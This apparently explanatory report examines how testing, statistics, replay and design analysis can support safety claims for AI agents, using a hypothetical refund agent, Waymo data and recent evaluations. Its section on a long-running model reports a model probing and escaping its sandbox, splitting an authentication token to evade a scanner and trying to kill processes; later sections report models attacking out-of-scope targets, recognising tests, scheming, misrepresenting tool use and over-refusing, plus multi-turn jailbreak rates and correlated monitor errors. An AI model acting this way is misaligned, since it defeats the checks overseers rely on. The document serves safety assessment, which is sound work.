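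Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either, because the frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini found that in one command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing grew nearly twelvefold. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) likewise found that statistical methods in general require an exorbitant amount of testing for life-critical software, and that models of how reliability grows during debugging don't remove the need for it.

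A large test or a fortnight of traffic could support the retailer's claim, but these results rule out testing as the main support for some claims about frontier AI. Under the rule of three, supporting Buhl and colleagues' yearly limit of 1 in 10 million for a mass-casualty event would take 30 million years of operation without one.

### Counting miles

Driverless cars fall between these extremes, and they have by far the best public record of any AI system that can kill people. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that such cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before they went on sale, because test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to cover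 those distances. Paddock told GlobalSpec that the most any developer had then logged was about 1.3 million miles.

The amount of driving needed depends mainly on how rare the event is. American traffic kills slightly more than one person per 100 million miles. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires about 270 million miles without a death to show that the rate is no higher. Crashes are far more frequent. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, read the same analysis as requiring only about a million miles to show that a driverless car crashes no more often than a human driver. He thought crashes might be the more useful measure, since seat belts and airbags will still keep many of them from being fatal.

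Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has published data on 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel up to June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same five urban areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Fewer crashes than the benchmark predicts |
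|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 55 (95%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 357 (82%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 841 (82%) |
| Death alone | Not reported separately | – | – |

The serious-injury figure is based on few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply about three, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. But the same kind of calculation as for the refund agent gives an upper limit of 0.029 serious-injury crashes per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. Chance is therefore a poor explanation of the difference, and any serious doubt has to be about whether the two rates are comparable.

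Waymo builds the human benchmark from police reports and estimates of distance driven. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe in *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash rates by crash type* how the company matches the benchmark to its own vehicle type, roads and locations. Waymo also corrects the benchmark for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists, and that the 32% figure is a national estimate that may be wrong for particular cities.

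Some independent support comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund and which examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the overall rates per million miles were 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its mileage.

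Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car and may be distracted, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than a careful person in a new car. Waymo's answer is a joint study with the insurer Swiss Re, which compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those from human-driven cars of the latest model years. Waymo's property damage claims were 86% lower and its injury claims 90% lower. The study addresses much of the objection about older cars, but not the objection about distracted drivers.

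The data support the claim that Waymo's cars have injured people much less often than the average driver on the surface streets of these areas. They provide no evidence about snow, because none of the cities gets much of it, or about motorways, which the comparison excludes. They also provide little evidence about the current software by itself. In the answers that accompany an earlier edition of the data, Waymo explains that it pools software versions because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics.

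Whether Waymo's death rate is lower than human drivers' remains an open question. At the national average, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so a fleet no safer than average would have at most one death about a fifth of the time. The national rate is also a rough guide for city streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company still hasn't driven enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. The Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, so a useful comparison of deaths may soon be possible.

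This is consistent with Kalra and Paddock's argument, which was about proving safety before release. Waymo's record comes from carrying passengers, and the company says it uses the record to check its earlier judgement, while its decisions to release software rest on a safety case. Live traffic can likewise confirm the retailer's claim fairly quickly, but the retailer needs some other justification for the first day of deployment.

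### Adding what the assessor already knows

Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine test results with other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Hardly anyone can defend a complete distribution, however. An engineer may be able to justify "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000", but not how that 80% is divided among the rates below 1 in 1,000. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore considers every prior consistent with the partial statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to driverless cars and allows for records that contain some failures, since AI systems do fail in operation.

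For the refund agent, let b be the claimed limit of 1 in 100,000. Suppose that before testing, the assessor has confidence θ that the agent meets a stricter target ε of 1 in a million. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and all the remaining probability just above b, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. After n clean sessions, the confidence that the rate is no higher than b is

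θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence in the target needs about 83,000 clean sessions to reach 95% confidence in the claim. Starting at 80% raises the requirement to 173,000 sessions, and starting at 50% raises it to 327,000. That last figure is more than the rule of three requires, so a prior that weak does not reduce the testing needed.

The stricter target is essential. If the assessor's only prior belief is 80% confidence in the claim itself, the least favourable prior puts the failure rate of agents that meet the claim exactly at the limit, and the rate of those that don't just above it. Both kinds of agent are then almost equally likely to complete a test without failures, so confidence stays at 80% however long the test runs. The retailer therefore needs a reason to think that its agent is much better than the claim requires.

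Such reasons are difficult to find for AI. Littlewood and Strigini showed that a supplier's good record is only weak evidence. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. Even this figure assumes that the next project is like the others. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) found that fairly high prior confidence could reduce the test miles for a driverless car to a feasible number. It also concluded that data from previous versions would probably be unusable for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain the networks well enough to say what carries over to the new version.

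Later work gives more reason for hope. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes research by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that lets an assessor apply evidence from one version to the next, provided that the assessor can assume the change was an improvement. This assumption is hard to justify for AI models, because a new version can be safer in one respect and harder to monitor in another, as Astra was compared with Sol. The same review describes another approach, which links the method to staged release. The operator starts with a small fleet, uses its clean record to support a cautious prediction for a limited period, and expands the fleet as the predictions tighten. This would suit the retailer well, since it could begin with a low refund limit and 1% of its customers.

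### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only passes and failures discards information. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of the harmful answer the message's elicitation probability. By measuring this probability for each message in a small test, the researchers can see how close the AI model came to failing, even if it never did.

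Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the riskiest messages. Suppose that among 1,000 test messages, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻³. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 reduces the exponent from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. Under the pattern they use, each further tenfold step reduces it by another quarter, to 2.25, then 1.69, then 1.27. The worst message in a million would then succeed about once in every 18 attempts, though a test that sent each of the 1,000 messages once would probably have produced no failures. The pattern comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. In practice, they take a double logarithm to turn the curve into a straight line, then fit that line to the ten highest scores.

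Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model without the usual refusal training wrote 100,000 requests for each. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests and compared each forecast with the result for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful text because this was more efficient than judging whole answers.

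The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst case 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. Underestimates, the dangerous kind of error, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still large, a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), which suggests that some forecasts were very far off. For a claim with a hard limit, like the retailer's, an error of a factor of ten could mean a hundred bad sessions a month instead of ten.

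The method assumes that messages in deployment come from the same distribution as the test messages, that attackers don't adapt to what they learn, and that the worst failures lie further along the same curve as the near misses. If no test conversation combines store credit with a cancelled order, the ten highest scores won't reflect a failure that only this combination causes. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample may not capture the extreme tail, and that relying on ten scores makes a forecast sensitive to which messages were sampled. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) extends this work with a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each message, but its forecasts also depend on future messages being independent draws from a known distribution. Extrapolation is probably most useful as a warning. A forecast that the agent will exceed its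 limit is a good reason to delay a launch, but a favourable forecast would need support from other evidence.

### Multiplying safeguards

The retailer can avoid most of the testing by dividing its claim among several safeguards, as it did in its original tree. It needs about 3,000 clean sessions to support an attempt rate of at most 1 in 1,000. It also needs 59 blocked attempts in a row to show that the payment system lets through at most 5% of attempts, and 14 catches in a row to show that staff miss at most 20% of the rest. These 3,070 or so trials appear to replace 300,000. Each result has a 5% chance of being misleading, so the risk that at least one is misleading may be as high as 15%, but a modest amount of extra testing of each part could reduce that risk. The main drawback is that this approach assumes the rates multiply.

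Consider three safeguards that each miss 1 attack in 100. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past all three once in a million times:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a cause that also defeats the other two. Those attacks get through at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, and the independent misses add almost nothing. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason, and it makes the system's failure rate about a thousand times higher than the product of the three miss rates. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would not stop these attacks.

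Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. The versions would run side by side and vote, so the majority would override any single mistake. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this by running 27 versions, written independently from one specification, on a million test cases each. According to Ganssle, a writer on embedded software, many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the experimenters rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They limited that conclusion to the problem in their experiment. Supporters of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini,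 in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much.

Programs can fail together even if their programmers didn't copy each other or make the same slip, because some inputs are harder than others. If 2% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on half of these and never on the rest, then each fails on 1 input in 100. Both would fail on 1 input in 10,000 if their failures were independent across all inputs, but if they are independent only within the hard inputs, both fail on 1 in 200. Similarly, a forged order record may get a refund past both the retailer's payment system and the employee who checks it. If 20 of the 50 attempts that reach staff each month use such forgeries, staff will miss those 20 and a fifth of the other 30, so 26 bad payments go out instead of 10.

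Measuring the overlap directly takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1 attack in 100. For all three together to miss only 1 in a million, at most about 1 in 10,000 of their misses can share a cause. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30,000 attacks that one safeguard missed and at least one of the others caught. Collecting 30,000 misses takes 3 million attacks, which is the same test the retailer would have needed for the whole system. Littlewood and Strigini identified this circularity in 1993, as did Butler and Finelli.

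One alternative is to include a safeguard so simple that engineers can argue it has no faults. A few lines of code that reject every refund above £100 might qualify. If the code is faultless, it will block those refunds regardless of which inputs the AI model gets wrong, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the engineers are right about the code. Nobody can make this argument for a safeguard that is a large neural network.

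Many newer safeguards are like that, because developers use one language model to monitor another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. With four options, random mistakes would coincide a third of the time. The study found that models' errors were correlated, substantially more so when the models shared a developer or an underlying architecture. Errors were also more strongly correlated among accurate models than among weak ones. So if the retailer buys a better monitor, that monitor may miss fewer attempts overall, but the attempts it misses are more likely to be ones the agent also got wrong.

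The measure is limited as evidence about safeguards because it compares the two models' answers to questions that both got wrong, whereas a safety case needs the rate at which a monitor approves actions that the agent should not have taken. Similar results with other measures of agreement make the finding more robust, but they don't supply that rate. The retailer can estimate it by giving the monitor unauthorised refunds that its own agent attempted in testing. Using fraud examples that people wrote for the test would make the monitor look more independent than it is.

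## Do test results carry over to real use?

A test with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate only for sessions like those tested. A larger test reduces the statistical uncertainty but doesn't correct for differences between the test and real use.

In a well-known example from medicine, Epic, an American maker of electronic health records, sold hospitals a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the tool on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and measured 0.63. At the threshold the hospital had chosen, the tool raised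 an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The sample included about 2,500 patients with sepsis, so chance cannot explain the lower accuracy. The study had different patients from Epic's tests and a different way of deciding who had sepsis. Its figures describe only the old version of the tool. Epic later overhauled it and, according to the health news site STAT, advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

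The refund agent's test can differ from real use in its inputs, task length, tools and permissions, and the AI model may also detect that it is being tested. Most of these differences can bias the result in either direction.

### Inputs

Testers often choose prompts because they are difficult, which makes the measured failure rate too high. Suppose a fifth of the retailer's test customers are fraudsters, and the agent fails in 1 of every 1,000 sessions with a fraudster and never with anyone else. The test gives a failure rate of 1 in 5,000, which is twenty times the claimed limit. If only 1% of real customers are fraudsters, the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the agent just meets the claim. If the retailer knows its operational profile, it can correct for the mix of customers, but not for kinds of fraud that none of its testers thought of. Leaving these out makes the measured rate too low.

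Anthropic published recommendations for safety evaluations on 13 November 2026. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports the company's warning that results can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and on the order of the answer options. Multiple-choice results may not carry over to real use, because real customers don't give the agent a list of options.

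Anthropic also objects to measuring safety by refusal rates. An AI model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on such a test but would leave a person in crisis without help. People ask many questions about biology and cybersecurity for legitimate reasons, so Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A refund agent that refused everyone would be useless, but the retailer's safety claim would still be true because the agent would never make an unauthorised payment.

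### Length

The retailer's claim is about sessions, but many tests measure failures per reply. If 1 reply in 100,000 is bad and a session has ten replies, about 1 session in 10,000 will include a bad reply, or 100 sessions a month instead of ten. This calculation assumes that replies fail independently. Fraudsters can cause a higher failure rate because they can use each reply to decide what to try next.

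Anthropic's main argument against single-prompt tests in its November paper, as quoted by Ryan, is that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Business Standard describes one of the paper's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation shows that the user wants to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate. This makes the test longer and more adaptive, but the simulated user may still be a poor imitation of a professional fraudster.

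Cisco tested 15 AI models from five American companies with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attackers' success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversation. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 it rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%, and for Anthropic's Claude models from a few per cent to between 11% and 16%. But all three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversation, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate of all at about 8%. A buyer therefore can't predict how a model will do in conversation by applying a standard correction to its single-prompt score, and may rank models wrongly by comparing those scores. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models, so the individual rates matter less now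 than the size and variety of the gaps.

### The long-running model of July 2026

The clearest case of a failure that appeared only in long tasks comes from OpenAI. The company had built an AI model to work unaided for very long periods and had used it to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company allowed limited, monitored internal use of the model.

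In one incident, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them through GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to block such access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published its result. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

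In another incident, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's server. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner did not detect the complete token. It told the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

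OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. The first incident suggests that one reason is test length. If a model needs an hour to find a hole in its sandbox, a ten-minute test will record no escapes, however many times the developer repeats it. The second incident would also be hard to catch by checking one action at a time, because each step can look acceptable by itself.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new adversarial evaluations. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and trained this one to retain them better. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all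 the missed ones low severity. A reviewer might question that rating, since in one of them the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, although the command timed out before taking effect.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It also reports, without giving figures, that improving the model's results on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. The company changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls as well, so an outsider can't tell how much the evaluations contributed or how well they predicted behaviour in use. The replay is also weak evidence about new situations, because it used situations in which OpenAI had already seen failures. The case is much better evidence for limited release, because problems that the earlier tests had missed came to light while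 few people were using the model.

### Tools, permissions and settings

An AI system can look too safe when it is tested without its real tools. For example, an agent can't pay the wrong person if the test gives it no way to make payments. A system can also look less safe than it is when it is tested without its real safeguards. Developers often remove safeguards on purpose to measure the AI model by itself, and the failure rate may then be far higher than in the finished product.

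OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports measurements on a problem close to the retailer's. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It then ran the same kinds of task with a confirmation policy, which specifies when the model should stop and ask for the user's approval.

| Bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, without policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
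|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

OpenAI designed these tasks to cause trouble, so the percentages don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use, but the differences between them are still informative. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths but Astra's by only about a third, and it didn't improve Astra's handling of data. If the retailer had measured the policy's benefit on Sol and then switched to Astra, it would have overestimated that benefit, particularly for disclosures.

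Small changes in the wording of instructions can change a test result. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Settings with no obvious connection to safety can have a similar effect. In Cisco's tests, attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time in conversation, and Help Net Security reports that switching on its reasoning mode roughly halved that rate. Testers therefore need to record the exact instructions and settings, and the operator has to use the same ones.

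### Recognising the test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make the results of a safety test look too good, because the model may behave better when it expects to be graded. It can also make them look too bad, if the model acts carelessly because it thinks the setting isn't real. In a test of dangerous skills, a model that recognises the test might deliberately underperform, so its measured ability would be too low.

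Researchers usually measure test awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of test runs during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that awareness was a cause of good behaviour, since their models acted covertly less often when they were aware of the test than when they were not. This weakens their finding that extra safety training reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, because part of the drop may have come from the models recognising the tests.

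According to OpenAI, Apollo found remarks about being tested in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning effort setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs at the same setting. At the maximum setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Apollo used different tests in 2025, so these numbers don't form a trend with its figures from that year. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

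When an AI model writes that it is in a test, that run is poor evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one, but it doesn't show that the model would otherwise have behaved worse. To establish that, researchers have to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested, keep the task the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. Reading the model's reasoning afterwards isn't enough, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own monitor for such cases doesn't establish causation.

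The agent's remark may also be false. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the results exaggerate the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, AI models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then took actions outside their scope. An agent can cause harm by wrongly believing that its surroundings are simulated, so the retailer can't ignore a wrongful refund in testing just because the agent wrote that the customer was probably fake.

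A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The copies recognised all the transcripts from a set of tests for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. During the tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an evaluation of its alignment in only 1.2% of runs. It could evidently tell tests from real use, though it may not have thought about the question until someone asked. Transformer, a news publication about AI, notes that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than the measured one. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that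 Anthropic's 2026 risk report says its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

The retailer could discard the sessions in which the AI model mentions a test, but this would leave less evidence, and the remaining sessions may be the easy ones. If half of its 300,000 clean sessions contained such a remark, 150,000 would remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate would double to 2 in 100,000. Even this limit may be too low. An elaborate fraud is more likely to prompt such a remark than a request to return shoes, so the retailer would be discarding the sessions it most needs.

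Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says a clean assessment should increase confidence only if it would have detected misalignment. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent has a serious hidden fault, and that an agent without the fault always passes the test. If the test catches the fault 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of a fault to about 1%. If the agent recognises most of the test's traps, so the test catches the fault only 30% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 7%.

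### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new AI model write the next reply. Another AI model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast of the rate after release, which they could later check by grading real replies in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

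The typical forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was fairly good, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the AI model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. If the retailer forecast ten bad sessions a month and underestimated by the same factor, it would get 210.

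Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One used a test made of prompts on which earlier AI models had misbehaved, and covered only 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous release. The table shows for how many kinds the replay came closer to GPT-5.4's real rate than each simpler forecast did.

| Kinds of misbehaviour | Replay beat the test of past failures | Replay beat "no change" |
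|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

The replay did best where the rate had changed a lot, but a developer doesn't know before the release which rates will change. Over all 20 kinds, it was no better than assuming no change. Unlike that assumption, though, it can show in advance that a rate may change. Of 13 large changes across several releases, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 12, compared with 7 for the test of past failures.

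OpenAI deserves credit for registering its forecasts publicly, but it filed only the first of two sets before GPT-5.4 came out. That set, filed on 6 March 2026, did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI filed an improved set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors in the figures for the simpler forecasts. Correcting them made the replay look less impressive, and Williams and colleagues accept that its remaining advantage over the test of past failures does not count as a confirmed prediction.

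The large errors came mainly from imperfect reconstruction of the tools and other conditions of use, not from changes in what users asked. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removed any difference in the inputs, the replayed rates still differed from the real ones. They estimate that if those conditions had been reconstructed perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

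Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on files and accounts that have since changed. OpenAI uses another AI model to imitate the tools' responses, with help from a copy of the original files and a record of past responses. When a judge had to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one imitated, it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time at first and 49.5% with all the improvements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This measures how realistic the replay looks, not how accurately it forecasts. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4's replayed misbehaviour rates roughly matched its real ones in internal coding work, but predicting a new AI model's behaviour is a harder test.

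Replay also makes a test harder to recognise, at least for some AI models. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests and 5.4% of real ones, compared with about 99% or more for conventional evaluations. Astra's reasoning, however, showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of replayed coding tasks but in only 0.76% of the original sessions. Those sessions came from a mixture of older AI models, so Astra may just mention tests more often, including in real use. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither Astra nor Sol had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. That comparison can't rule out awareness that the models didn't express.

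Replay would help the retailer with common failures, but probably not with its main claim. OpenAI did not expect its experiments to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The retailer's limit is lower, at about 1 bad reply in a million, assuming ten replies to a session. A much larger replay could measure a rate that low, but would still miss frauds that customers had never tried before.

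Before launch, the retailer has no conversations with the agent, though it may have old chats between customers and human staff. OpenAI's work with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, suggests how well such a substitute might work. Forecasts for the GPT-5 series were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on recent private data. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times larger for the failures most connected with agents' work, such as misreporting whether a task was complete. Issuing refunds is that sort of work, so the retailer shouldn't expect chat logs alone to predict the agent's failure rate.

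### Incident tests and staged release

In OpenAI's comparison, the test of past failures predicted the direction of change correctly in 7 of 13 cases, little better than chance. This result is the nearest thing to a measurement of how well evaluations built from incidents predict later behaviour. The test concerned harmful content in chats, so tests built from agents' mistakes may do better.

The way test prompts are selected may be part of the problem. Suppose an AI model fails at random on 1% of prompts, and testers run it on 10,000. They collect the 100 or so prompts on which it failed and try them again. The same model now fails on about one of them, so it seems to have improved even though it hasn't changed. Real failures are less random than this, but the effect still makes any test built from an old version's failures overstate how much the next version has improved. Such a test is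 better for checking whether a known fault has returned than for estimating how often the AI system will fail.

Astra's results also show that good behaviour in one test may not carry over to another. Astra left every tempting target alone in the simulation that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has since clarified that it did not create training exercises to match this test, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This reduces the earlier concern that Astra had practised for the test. But in exercises that the AI Security Institute based on different incidents, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions did not mention the internet. A reviewer who saw only OpenAI's result would have judged Astra too favourably.

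Staged release avoids the problem of imitation, because real customers use the real system. Its results still have to carry over from the first customers to later ones, and from the first weeks to later months. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more within the lifetime of one release than between one release and the next. OpenAI was changing its system prompts during that time, which may explain some of the variation. For the retailer, a first month without problems among 1% of its customers would be good evidence about ordinary returns but much weaker evidence about organised fraud, because fraudsters may not target the agent until it handles enough money to be worth their time.

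## How far can analysis of a system's design predict what it will do?

Analysis can cover every session, including frauds that nobody has tried yet, because engineers reason from how the system works rather than from the sessions they tested. How much they can conclude depends on which part of the system they analyse.

The earlier version of the retailer's payment code compared each refund with the price of the order, so it could pay two full refunds on the same order. A better version keeps a running total T of what it has already refunded on an order with price P. It accepts a new refund r only if T + r ≤ P, and then adds r to T. We can easily prove that total refunds never exceed the price, because the total starts at zero and the code rejects any refund that would raise it above P. This holds whatever the customer writes and whatever the AI model decides.

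The proof relies on assumptions, and each suggests a possible defeater. The code must handle refunds on the same order one at a time, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise both read the old total and pass the check. The agent must also have no other way to pay, such as store credit. Engineers can investigate both assumptions by reading the code and listing the agent's permissions, without predicting the AI model's behavior.

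The proof limits the loss on each order but not the number of sessions that end badly. If a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived and the agent refunds the full price, the code has worked exactly as the engineers proved it would. Whether the customer was entitled to the money depends on whether the parcel arrived, and the retailer has no formula for determining that. The agent judges the customer's story using a trained network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody has a proof about that judgement.

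Analysis generally predicts best when a few simple parts determine the behaviour and people can inspect them. Proofs about such parts are getting easier to produce. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, describes how Google DeepMind used AI agents over four weeks to prove key cryptographic guarantees of the Signal messaging protocol. The agents found no new flaws in the parts they checked. When DeepMind gave them older versions with known flaws, they identified the flaws and could not complete the proof, which is some evidence that the method doesn't approve everything. The project covered only parts of the protocol, but a retailer's payment rules are much simpler than cryptography.

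### What a proof about a neural network proves

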